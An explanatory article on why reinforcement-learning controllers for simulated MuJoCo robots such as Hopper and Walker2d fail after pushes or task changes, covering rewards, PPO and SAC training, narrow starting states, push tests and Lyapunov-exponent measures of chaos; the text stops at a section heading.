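# Why reinforcement learning policies for simulated MuJoCo robots fail after small disturbances and task changes

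## The simulated robots, the training and the score

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program tries a motor command, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards commands that bring more reward. The standard tasks for simulated robots run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch the ground or each other. Controllers trained there run, hop and push objects well, but many fail after a small change, such as a push, a heavier torso, a slightly wrong sensor reading or a goal in a new place. This large loss of performance after a small change is called brittleness.

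*Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-legged walker that was trained to a score of 5,867, slightly above the 5,594 that a neural network had reached on the same task. The walker walks well from an upright start, but a small disturbance makes it fall, and then it cannot get up. The robots' bodies, the training method and what the score counts help explain how the same controller can score so high and still fall this way.

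### Hopper and the other bodies

Many of the experiments use Hopper. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reference page from the organisation that maintains the tasks, describes a one-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane and so cannot fall sideways. Three hinges join its torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. A motor command is three numbers between −1 and 1, one torque per hinge. The observation is eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the three joint angles, and six velocities (forward, vertical, the rotation of the torso, and one per hinge). It omits the horizontal position, so the same stride produces the same observations wherever it occurs.

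In Hopper-v5, the current version, a new command goes out every 8 milliseconds, because the simulator advances four steps of 2 milliseconds under each one. An episode lasts at most 1,000 commands, or eight seconds. The reward at each step is

reward = 1 + forward speed (m/s) − 0.001 × (sum of the squared commands)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. The last term hardly matters, since full torque on all three hinges subtracts only 0.003. A full episode therefore scores about 1,000 plus 1,000 times the average speed. The page lists a reward threshold of 3,800, which requires an average speed of 2.8 metres per second, or about 22 metres in eight seconds. A hopper that moves at that speed but falls after one second scores about 475.

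Every episode starts with the hopper upright, its torso at 1.25 metres, with random offsets of at most 0.005 in each position and velocity. An episode ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres, if it tilts by 0.2 radians (about eleven degrees), or if any other position or velocity reaches 100 in magnitude. These rules are called termination conditions.

The Foundation's pages *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant*, *Humanoid* and *Pusher* give the same details for the other bodies.

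| Task | Body | Commands | Observations | Control step | Episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, in a plane | 3 | 11 | 8 ms | torso too low, or tilt reaches 0.2 rad |
| Walker2d | two legs, in a plane | 6 | 17 | 8 ms | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt beyond 1 rad |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, in a plane | 6 | 17 | 50 ms | never |
| Ant | four legs, in three dimensions | 8 | 105 | 50 ms | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
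| Humanoid | legs, trunk and arms, in three dimensions | 17 | 348 | 15 ms | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |
| Pusher | robot arm and a loose cylinder | 7 | 23 | 50 ms | never |

Some details of the environments affect how to read a result. HalfCheetah has no bonus for staying upright and no termination condition, so the episode continues if the cheetah flips over. Humanoid's bonus is 5 per step, so a humanoid that merely stands for all 1,000 steps scores about 5,000. In Pusher, the arm has 100 steps to push a cylinder to a goal. The cylinder starts in a different place each time, but the goal is fixed. Walker2d had a friction of 0.9 on the right foot and 1.9 on the left up to version 4. Version 5 set both to 1.9, so the "unaltered" walker in an older paper differs slightly from the current one.

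None of these bodies is a realistic robot. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* states this and dates the models to around 2012. The announcement also reports that current algorithms solve even the hardest tasks. Solving a task here means getting a high score in the unaltered simulator.

### What training maximises

All of this work uses four terms. The state is the full set of positions and velocities of the body at one instant, and in most of these tasks the observation contains nearly all of it. The policy, written π, is the learned function from observations to motor commands. It can be simple. Rajeswaran and colleagues got competitive scores on most of the tasks with policies that only take weighted sums of the observations. The dynamics, written P, is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the command. Masses, friction, gravity and motor strength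 are all part of P. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode.

Starting poses vary a little and the commands are partly random, so the quantity of interest is an average. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of training methods and robustness tests, write it in essentially this form:

J(π, P) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P, where r₁ to r_T are the rewards at successive steps. Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest J(π, P₀), where P₀ is the one set of physics built into the task. The search doesn't use J for any other P, so two policies with the same expected return under P₀ can have very different returns under other physics.

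### How PPO and SAC improve a policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which works in rounds. In each round, the program runs the current policy for a few thousand steps. The policy network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each motor, and the program draws the command from that curve, so the robot keeps trying slight variations. A second network predicts how much reward usually follows from each state. The advantage, A, is the reward that followed minus this prediction, so it is positive when a command turned out better than usual.

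The update then makes commands with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Let ρ be the new probability of a command divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a good command had a probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 improves this objective and raising it further adds nothing, so the policy has no incentive to lurch after one lucky batch. The cap makes a great deal of difference. Across seven MuJoCo tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with the cap and −0.39 without it. After several passes over the batch the program collects fresh data and starts again. TRPO, an older relative, limits the average change in the policy directly instead of clipping.

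PPO does not use the equations of motion. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) describes it as treating the environment as a black box, collecting trajectories and adjusting the policy based on the rewards. Friction, for example, affects what the policy learns only through the states the robot passed through and the rewards that followed. If the floor was never slippery during training, the data contain no information about slippery floors.

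SAC makes more use of old experience. It stores past steps (up to a million in the runs by Chen and colleagues) and uses them to train a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward for taking a command in a given state. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) describes the two steps that this family of algorithms alternates. First, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the reward just received plus the critic's estimate for the next state. Then it adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. TD3, from the same family, learns a single command for each state, while SAC learns a probability distribution over commands and adds a bonus for policy entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. Both train two critics to guard against over-optimistic estimates.

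Chen and colleagues train SAC for one million steps and PPO for two million. On Hopper, that is a little over two hours of simulated movement for SAC and about four and a half for PPO, all with the same gravity and the same robot body.

The usual score also comes from training. Schulman and colleagues scored each run by its average return over the last 100 episodes of training. This is much like testing an image classifier on its training images, although the small random offsets make every episode slightly new. The physics, the reward and the range of starting poses are the same in training and scoring, so a policy can fit those conditions tightly without lowering its score.

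### Where a change can enter

Nominal conditions are the unaltered simulator settings of training, and a perturbation is any departure from them. Perturbations can act at several points in the loop between policy and body. The tests by Chen and colleagues give an idea of the sizes involved, on Hopper except where noted:

- Body state: a push of 60 newtons on the torso for 12 control steps, about a tenth of a second, once every two seconds.
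- Dynamics: gravity, body shape or motor strength at anything from 0.6 to 1.4 times the normal value.
- Observations: random noise on each reading, or an error of limited size that an adversary (a program searching for the most damaging input) picks to change the policy's command.
- Commands and their timing: a constant offset of 0.05 on every motor, or a command that takes effect one step late.
- Reward or goal: in Pusher, a goal 25 centimetres from its usual place.

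Chen and colleagues count pushes as a change of dynamics. Separating the two is useful here because a push puts the body in an unusual state but leaves the physics unchanged, whereas a heavier torso alters every step that follows. Their list also treats timing as a separate category. In tests modelled on the conditions of a real humanoid, a delay of one or two control steps cut Hopper's score by about two-thirds, even with the most robust policies in the library. A balancing robot that reacts 16 milliseconds late tends to fall over, while a robot arm might only be slow.

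Unlike the other changes, a new reward formula affects a finished policy's score but not its commands, because the policy no longer receives the reward. Chen and colleagues therefore apply their reward perturbations during training. Moving the goal can still change a finished policy's commands if the observation includes the goal's position. Pusher's observation includes the goal's three coordinates, though they never vary in the standard task.

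### Average case and worst case

Testing a policy π under several dynamics P₁ to Pₙ gives a return for each, J(π, P₁) to J(π, Pₙ). Two common summaries of these returns are average-case robustness, which is their mean, and worst-case robustness, which is the smallest of them. In the classical theory of robust control by reinforcement learning, the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over the whole set of dynamics.

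The choice can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented Hopper policies in three environments:

| | Nominal | Slippery floor | Heavy torso | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3,600 | 3,400 | 500 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Policy B | 2,400 | 2,300 | 2,200 | 2,300 | 2,200 |

Policy A is faster and has a higher mean score, but policy B never falls and has a much higher minimum score. Which one is "more robust" depends on how serious a fall would be. A is probably fine for an animation, while B looks like the safer choice for an expensive machine.

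Both numbers also depend on which environments the tester includes, so a claim of robustness means little without that list. If a second heavy-torso setting with the same returns is added, A's mean drops to 2,000 and B's only to 2,275, so B now has the higher mean as well as the higher minimum. Adding an environment with gravity so strong that both policies collapse immediately, with a return of 100, would make their minimums equal even though neither policy has changed.

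### Measuring brittleness

The most direct measure is the largest push a policy survives. Rajeswaran and colleagues use a close variant. They apply a force to the hopper or walker for half a second along its direction of travel and record how far the robot travels. The result is easy to picture, but it depends on the direction and duration of the push, and presumably on when in the stride the push occurs.

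Another measure is the share of nominal return that a policy keeps. In the example above, under the heavy torso, A keeps 14 per cent and B keeps 92. Percentages make it easier to compare tasks, but a policy can keep a high share and still perform poorly. A hopper that only balanced on its foot would score about 1,000 and might keep nearly all of that under quite large changes, despite being useless at hopping. The problem is worse for Humanoid because of its bonus of 5 per step. The nominal return should therefore appear beside the share kept.

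Chen and colleagues avoid dividing by each policy's own return. They fix two reference returns per task and report

score = 100 × (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

For Hopper, the reference return is −20 for a random policy and 3,234 for an expert policy, so a return of 1,600 becomes a score of about 50. Scores can exceed 100, and a policy at the 3,800 threshold would score 117.

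The most informative measure is a sweep, in which the tester varies one parameter in steps and records the return at each value. For Hopper, Chen and colleagues freeze the policy and test it at 0.9 and 1.1 times normal gravity, then 0.8 and 1.2, and so on out to 0.6 and 1.4. A sweep shows whether the return falls gradually or suddenly, which a single percentage cannot. It can also show that a policy copes with weak gravity but fails under strong gravity.

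All of these measures describe one trained policy, but people usually want to make claims about a training method. Training starts from random network weights and proceeds through random commands, so the same algorithm with a different random seed (the number that fixes all those draws) can produce a different gait. Two gaits may score the same under nominal conditions but respond quite differently to a push. If a method produces a sturdy gait in half of its runs, three seeds will all come out sturdy one time in eight by luck, and five seeds about one time in thirty. Running more test episodes of one policy does not help, because they don't show how policies from other seeds would behave. Schulman and colleagues used three seeds per task, as did Rajeswaran and colleagues for their learning curves. Chen and colleagues used five on the standard tasks, with 20 test episodes per condition. With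 so few runs, a small gap between two methods may be noise, though a large one is believable.

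## Narrow starting states and what happens after a push

A Hopper episode starts within 0.005 of one upright pose and stops once the torso tilts by 0.2 radians, so the policy learns only from states it reaches before tilting that far. Early in training, most of the data show the hopper toppling over within a second or so. As the policy improves, the hopper settles into a repeating gait, and after that nearly all the data come from states close to that gait. In the space of all positions and velocities, the gait is a closed loop, and the training data form a thin tube around it because the random part of each command pushes the hopper slightly off the loop.

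A push can take the body out of this tube. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (Xia, Choi and colleagues, 2024) models a push as a sudden jump in the robot's state, after which the ordinary physics resumes. The policy network still produces a command in the new state, as it does for any eleven numbers. But PPO only adjusts the probabilities of commands that the hopper tried in states it reached. In other states, the command depends on how the network extrapolates. Close to the tube, the extrapolated command may be good enough. Further out, a poor command can carry the hopper even further away, where the next command is even less reliable.

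The termination condition removes the experience that would help most. The training data contain no hopper that leans past 0.2 radians and comes back, and none that gets up from the floor. PPO also discards each batch of data after use, so the clumsy falls of early training drop out once the hopper moves well. (SAC's store of old steps keeps them for longer.)

Designers have good reasons for both restrictions. In *DeepMimic* (2018), Peng, Abbeel and colleagues trained simulated characters to imitate motion-capture clips. They point out that without early termination, the first data would mostly show a character struggling on the ground. Their backflip policy reached a return of 0.79 with early termination and 0.38 without it, where 1 is the highest possible return. For walking, the difference was negligible. Similar starting poses also help a policy explore, according to *On the Emergence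 of Whole-body Strategies from Humanoid Robot Push-recovery Learning* (2021), which adds pushes during training to widen the range of states again.

### High scores from very simple policies

A thin tube of data would matter less if a high score required good balance anyway. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that it requires surprisingly little. Their simplest policy is linear: each motor command is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant and some random noise. For Hopper that is 33 weights and 3 constants. Their other policy first turns the observations s into a few hundred wavy features,

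yᵢ = sin( (Pᵢ₁s₁ + Pᵢ₂s₂ + …) / ν + φᵢ )

and then takes a weighted sum of those. The program draws the numbers P and φ at random and never changes them, ν sets how quickly the features vary, and training adjusts only the final weights.

They trained both kinds with a natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO. Ordinary gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction g that raises the return fastest. The natural version measures the size of a step by how much the command probabilities change:

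new weights = old weights + √( δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g) ) · F⁻¹g

F is the Fisher matrix, which relates a change in the weights to the resulting change in those probabilities. The square root scales every update to the same size. Setting δ = 0.05 worked for all the tasks.

| Task | Linear | Random features | Neural network (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
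| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy scores within one per cent of the network on Hopper and Humanoid, and the random-features policy outscores the network on every task except Ant. The comparison is slightly inexact because the network scores came from a public website and the simple policies were scored with command noise switched off (with it on, the linear policy scored 3,466 on Hopper). Still, these tasks clearly don't require a large network.

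Later work simplified the controllers further. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained a linear policy by trying small random changes to its weights and moving towards those that earned more reward. Their best humanoids scored over 11,500, the highest result in the literature at the time. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) removed the policy's observations. Each joint follows a sine wave with a tuned amplitude, offset and phase, about a dozen parameters in all. A simple motor controller steers each joint towards its target angle, but no part of the system responds when the torso tips over. Across five MuJoCo tasks and ten seeds, this did about as well as PPO, though not as well as SAC.

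This last result seems to reveal the most about brittleness. A fixed rhythm can't correct a stumble, so if it can score roughly as well as PPO, a score at PPO's level is no evidence that a policy can. The rhythm's scores dropped when Raffin and colleagues applied random 5-newton pushes. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) goes further and suggests that success on these benchmarks has more to do with exploiting MuJoCo's approximations than with learning a reasonable walk. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the simplicity of the policies, since engineers have long used linear feedback to balance real machines.

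### The push test

Rajeswaran and colleagues attributed the walker's falls to the narrow starts and the termination conditions, and rebuilt the tasks to test this. In the new version some walker episodes begin with the robot lying on the ground, and the swimmer and the ant start facing in random directions. No episode ends early. For the hopper and the walker, the reward at each step became

reward = forward speed − 3 × (torso height − desired height)² − 0.1 × (sum of the squared commands)

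The standard reward has no term for height because the episode ends when the robot falls. If the episode continues after a fall, the reward has to encourage getting up. Suppose the desired height is Hopper's standing height of 1.25 metres and a fallen hopper's torso lies at 0.25 metres. The hopper then loses 3 points per step, as much as it would earn by hopping at 3 metres per second. The ant's reward has the same form, with a smaller penalty for commands. The swimmer loses 0.1 points for each radian between its heading and the desired one.

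The rebuilt tasks also have weaker joints, heavier bodies or both. A very strong robot can solve most tasks easily, and these changes made the movements look more realistic.

The test compared three training set-ups for the walker and the hopper: narrow starts with termination, narrow starts without termination, and diverse starts without termination. Each robot began from the same position and velocity, and its score was the distance it covered despite the half-second push. For the swimmer, which has no termination condition to remove, the disturbance was a heading change of up to 90 degrees in either direction. None of the policies were trained with pushes, so any resistance had to come from the states visited during training.

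Diverse starts gave the best results, and policies with random features were more robust than linear ones. The hopper also learned to get up from the ground through a sequence of movements and then hop as usual, all with one policy. The walker with a linear policy could get up too, but its gait was less efficient. A policy with 500 random features did best on the rebuilt walker task, followed by a neural network. So a linear policy is enough for the standard tasks, but less so when the robot has to cope with many more states.

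It is hard to say how much of this is due to the starting states, because the rebuilt tasks also changed the rewards and physics. The push results appear mostly in a figure and a video, so the ranking is more useful than the size of the gaps. The learning curves average three seeds, which is few, especially for the walker. When Mania and colleagues ran their own method with 100 seeds per task, it succeeded on about 70 per cent of seeds for most bodies but only 20 per cent for the walker.

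### Changing only the starting poses

Three years later, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) ran a cleaner experiment in *Learning to Locomote*. They kept the reward and physics fixed and varied only the range of joint angles at the start of an episode. A parameter κ sets the width of that range. At κ = 0 the robot starts in nearly the same pose every time, and at κ = 1 each joint can start anywhere in its full range. They trained policies using TD3, with ten seeds per condition, in Bullet, another physics simulator with its own versions of the same bodies. This table shows some of the average returns. Each row compares two policies tested on the same wide range of starting poses, but only one was trained on that range.

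| Body | κ in the test | Trained on the same wide starts | Trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

The walker clearly shows the effect of narrow starting states. At κ = 0.5, the policy trained on them gets about a ninth of the return of the policy trained on wider ones, with the same body, algorithm and reward. On HalfCheetah, the narrow policy does slightly better. Reda and colleagues think the cheetah and the ant are less sensitive to the starting pose because they come to rest in a stable position after a fall, so different starts soon lead to similar states. This explanation fits the cheetah's results but fits the ant's less well, since the narrow ant policy lost nearly half its return.

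Wide starts slowed learning in most cases and lowered the final return. The walker trained and tested on narrow starts reached 2,459, against 1,793 at κ = 0.5. Part of that drop reflects harder tests, because some random poses probably lead to a fall whatever the policy does. At κ = 0.3, the walker still reached 2,359, or 96 per cent of the narrow result, and training on this moderate range more than tripled its return on those starts.

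Imitation learning shows a similar pattern. *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (2024) compared policies that imitated the same expert controller but learned from different states. The policy trained only on the expert's own runs handled pushes worst. An expert rarely stumbles, so its runs contain few examples of recovery. Adding data from random states helped, and adding data from dangerous states helped slightly more for most push directions.

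Much newer systems also show this gap. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six robot-arm policies on LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks. All six succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time from the standard starting positions, but the best succeeded only 64 per cent of the time when taking over partway through a run that had gone off course. The cause is only partly the same as for a MuJoCo hopper, because these policies were trained differently and an arm does not have to balance. But the instruction and the test of success stayed the same, so the main explanation is that the intermediate states were unfamiliar.

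### Many starts or varied starts

A policy could also fail because it has memorised a few starting states. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by limiting the random seeds used to set up training episodes. With one seed, every training episode begins the same way. They then scored the policy on 100 other seeds.

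The main MuJoCo task was Thrower, in which an arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. PPO policies scored −101 after training on one seed, −75 on two, −53 on five and −50 on a hundred (closer to zero is better), so training on five layouts was nearly as good as training on a hundred. In a harder version with five boxes, only one of which counted in each episode, there was still a gap between training and test scores after training on a hundred seeds. The policies generalised well in Reacher, where a two-link arm moves its tip to a target.

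They also checked whether a policy would learn noise. They divided the states into three regions and multiplied the reward in some of them by a random factor between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed. The Thrower policy learned these random rewards when trained with one seed. With a hundred seeds, the random rewards were much harder to learn, and the policy mostly learned the real task.

An ordinary hopper probably falls because its training starts are too alike, rather than because of this kind of memorisation. Standard training draws fresh offsets for every episode, so the policy sees thousands of different starts, but all of them lie within 0.005 of the same pose. Zhang and colleagues found supporting evidence when they multiplied the starting state by 100 at test time. The score fell by about 9 points both for policies with one training seed and for policies with a hundred. Training on more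 starts of the same kind raised scores overall but did not reduce the drop caused by a different kind of start.

Andersson and Doherty (2019) point out in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots* that if the physics is deterministic and the start never varies, the best policy amounts to one fixed path from start to goal, and feedback is unnecessary. They built a task with almost trivial physics but much more variety. A point-like robot has to reach the middle of a small square, at up to 2 metres per second, without hitting three round obstacles. With a narrow start and fixed obstacles, PPO learned this faster than it learns most MuJoCo tasks. With random starts and moving obstacles, it needed at least ten times as much experience. After 40 million steps the robot still had a hard collision every five to ten minutes, and runs of up to 120 million steps improved this only slightly. Starts and obstacles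 changed together, so the need for extra experience isn't all due to the starts. They and a colleague had already trained safe networks for harder versions by imitation, which suggests that the problem is the training method rather than the size of the network.

Choosing start states carefully can reduce the training needed. In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) begin episodes from states in a few expert demonstrations, favouring those from which the robot soon fails. If an episode can last H steps and the latest one from a given state lasted L, that state gets a weight of (H − L)/H, with a small minimum. Training was faster and the policy coped better with unfamiliar starts, but the method was tested only in a maze with lava pits.

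*SafeExplorer* (2026) instead trains a separate recovery policy, starting from heavily randomised poses, to take over when the main policy gets into trouble. Training this policy took 5 million steps for HalfCheetah, five times as many as Chen and colleagues use for an entire SAC run. For Walker2d, a direct count of how often the recovery policy saved a robot that was about to fall predicted how well it would work in practice, but its training return did not.

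### Comparing pushes, and two robots that stayed up

Force alone says little about how hard a push is. What matters more is how much it changes the body's velocity:

change in velocity = force × duration / mass

Chen and colleagues push Hopper with a force of 60 newtons for 0.096 seconds. Assuming Hopper has a mass of about 15 kilograms, the push changes its velocity by 60 × 0.096 / 15, or about 0.4 metres per second. The same push would change the velocity of a 45-kilogram humanoid by about 0.13 metres per second.

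The humanoid in *DeepMimic* weighs 45 kilograms. Peng and colleagues pushed its pelvis for 0.2 seconds, halfway through a motion cycle, and raised the force in steps of 10 newtons until the humanoid fell. The table converts some of these force limits.

| Movement | Direction of push | Largest force survived | Change in velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | forward | 720 N | 3.2 m/s |
| Running | sideways | 300 N | 1.3 m/s |
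| Walking | forward | 240 N | 1.1 m/s |
| Walking | sideways | 300 N | 1.3 m/s |
| Backflip | forward | 440 N | 2.0 m/s |
| Backflip | sideways | 100 N | 0.4 m/s |

The conversion is rough because it ignores the ground's force on the feet and any rotation the push causes. A push's duration also matters separately from its total impulse. The humanoid receives about 6 new commands during a 0.2-second push, while a hopper at the standard control rate receives about 60 during a half-second push, so the hopper's policy can respond while the force is still acting. A push at another point in the stride could also give a different limit.

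Even so, a runner that can withstand an extra 3.2 metres per second is robust, and it was never pushed in training. This counts somewhat against the narrow-data explanation, because training resembled the standard recipe in that every episode started on the motion clip and ended at a fall. But episodes could begin at any point of the clip, whereas Hopper always begins from a standstill. The policy also set target angles, and a spring-like controller at each joint computed the torques, which provides some correction between commands. In addition, the policy was rewarded for matching the clip's pose, and therefore for returning to the normal movement after a disturbance. Peng and colleagues suspect that the random variation of commands during training explains most of the robustness. They did not test these possible explanations separately under pushes, and most of their policies come from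 a single training run.

The other counterexample is the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated Minitaur with a version of SAC, again without pushes. The SAC policy withstood a sideways push of 220 newtons for half a second, while the best PPO policy from 1,000 training runs withstood 130 newtons. Since the robot and the length of the push were the same, the SAC policy survived a change in velocity about 1.7 times as large. A physical Minitaur, which learned to walk on real hardware in about two hours, recovered from all ten pushes the researchers gave it.

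Haarnoja and colleagues attribute the difference to SAC's bonus for random behaviour. That is plausible, but SAC, unlike PPO, also keeps its old data, including the early stumbles, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects. Having four legs also makes balance easier, but that can't explain a difference between two policies on the same robot.

These results show that narrow starts and early termination don't always produce a fragile policy, though the experiment by Reda and colleagues shows that narrow starts can make an enormous difference when everything else stays the same. The movements a robot has learned may matter as much as the poses it has seen. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), researchers pushed a real two-legged robot forward while it stood still. With policies trained only to stand, the robot lost its balance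 once it leaned beyond its feet, even when the training had included pushes. With a policy that had also learned to walk, the robot took a step and stayed up, although that policy had never practised standing under a push.

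## How a tiny difference grows until the robot falls

A walking robot and its policy form a loop, since each command changes the state that the policy reads next. With the random part of the commands switched off, the policy π and the dynamics P are both fixed rules, and together they make a single rule F:

next state = F(state) = P(state, π(state))

The first state then determines the rest of the episode. If two runs start in nearly the same state, each pass through the loop shrinks or enlarges the difference between them. An episode can have 1,000 passes, so even a slight tendency to enlarge differences can leave the two runs far apart.

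### Stable gaits and the way back to them

A steady gait is a path of poses and velocities that repeats with every stride. Xia and colleagues call it a hybrid limit cycle because the velocities jump each time a foot strikes the ground. The gait is stable if the robot returns to this path from any state close enough to it.

The region of attraction is the set of states from which the robot returns to the gait. After a push that leaves it inside this region, the robot loses some speed and may take a few uneven strides before it recovers. If the push takes it outside the region, a hopper usually falls, though it could also settle into another gait. Xia and colleagues built a controller for a simulated two-link walker (not a MuJoCo task) that keeps a library of gaits. After a strong push, it switches to a gait whose region contains the robot's new state.

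A marble in a bowl has the same two properties. The slope near the bottom determines how quickly the marble settles after a tiny nudge, and the height of the rim determines how hard a knock it can take. A bowl can be steep near the bottom and still have a low rim, so you can infer little about one property from the other.

The edge of the region from which the robot can recover is much harder to measure. The standard numerical method works on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten grid points per dimension, the grid for a state of four numbers has 10,000 points, while the grid for Hopper's six positions and six velocities has a trillion. Push tests are a crude substitute because each one tests the edge at a single point.

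### The Lyapunov exponent

For tiny nudges there is a standard measure, the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ. Let d₀ be the initial distance between two states and dₜ the distance after t steps. Then

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (d₀ → 0) (1/t) · ln( dₜ / d₀ )

This is the average exponential growth rate of a vanishingly small difference, in whichever direction grows fastest. For a small difference it means roughly

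dₜ ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

If λ is negative, the two runs converge. If it is positive, they separate.

Suppose λ is 0.1 per step and the initial difference is 0.0001. The difference reaches size 1 when e^(0.1t) = 10,000, so t = ln(10,000)/0.1, or about 92 steps. At Hopper's control rate, that is about three quarters of a second. A size of 1 could be a joint angle that is off by a full radian, so the two runs then have little in common. Improving precision to make the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays the separation by only 69 steps.

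The difference can't keep growing, because joints have limits and speeds stay finite. A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension of its state, and their sum is the growth rate of a small volume of states. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, the system is chaotic. Neighbouring runs separate while the volume shrinks, and they stay within a limited set of states but follow unpredictable paths through it. If the sum is also positive, the system is unstable.

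### Measuring chaos in trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained policies. They used seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo tasks. The three simple tasks are steering a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four are making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah run. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the highest possible return is 1,000.

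The experiments compared SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, each trained with three seeds per task, with a controller that did nothing. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on trajectories that the model predicts.

To estimate the exponents, the researchers started from a sampled state and added one displacement of size 0.0001 for each dimension (18 for the walker). They ran the system for ten steps, recorded how much each displacement had grown, then shrank them all back to their original size and made them perpendicular again. Shrinking the displacements keeps them from reaching the limit where they stop growing, and making them perpendicular keeps them from all turning towards the fastest-growing direction. A displacement that grows from 0.0001 to 0.00027 over ten steps contributes a rate of ln(2.7)/10, or about 0.1 per step. The researchers averaged these rates over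 1,000 steps and 20 starting states.

On the four walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced a positive largest exponent and a negative sum, so the movement was chaotic. On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, while Dreamer V3's were slightly positive. The idle controller had an exponent of zero on every task.

Young and Pugeault conclude from the zero that policies directly influence the stability of the system. That is true, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the chaos comes from the policy and how much from the difficulty of walking on two legs. A walker that receives no commands presumably collapses and lies still, and a slightly displaced one lies still in a slightly different place, so the difference between them neither grows nor shrinks.

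In one experiment, a SAC policy performed the walking task several times from the same starting position, except that the torso angle was changed by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs separated clearly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably. For a difference of 0.0005 degrees to become, say, 5 degrees in 50 steps, it has to grow at an exponential rate of about 0.18 per step. That is only slightly above Dreamer V3's average of 0.16 on the same task.

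They also treated the reward as a trajectory and computed its exponent, which was negative on the simple tasks and positive on the walker and cheetah tasks. When they varied the size of a single displacement on the walking task, the total reward jumped up and down instead of changing gradually, and a policy that did well on average did badly after some tiny displacements. An adversary with access to the sensors could look for those displacements.

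### Penalising divergence

The natural remedy is to include divergence in the training objective. Dreamer V3's model is partly random, so it can predict several different futures from one state. Young and Pugeault have it predict three and add their spread to the quantity that training minimises:

policy loss = usual loss + Σₜ [ Var(predicted states at t) + Var(internal representations at t) ]

Training penalizes the policy if the three predicted futures diverge within 15 steps. Their spread approximates λ and takes less compute to calculate, but how well it does so depends on the model's accuracy. The table shows the effect.

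| Task | λ, usual training | λ, with penalty | Return, usual | Return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

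Only the point mass became stable. For the standing walker, a difference of 0.0001 now takes about 141 steps to grow to 1, up from 55. For the walking walker, the number of steps rises only from 57 to 66. On Cartpole Swingup, the exponent increased.

The penalty also helped against random sensor noise on four of the six tasks tested, but these weren't the tasks where λ fell most. λ fell most on Walker Stand, which gained almost nothing under noise, while Cartpole Swingup gained even though its λ had risen. Either the penalty helps for some reason other than lowering λ, or three seeds are too few to reveal the pattern.

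### A reward for keeping to one path

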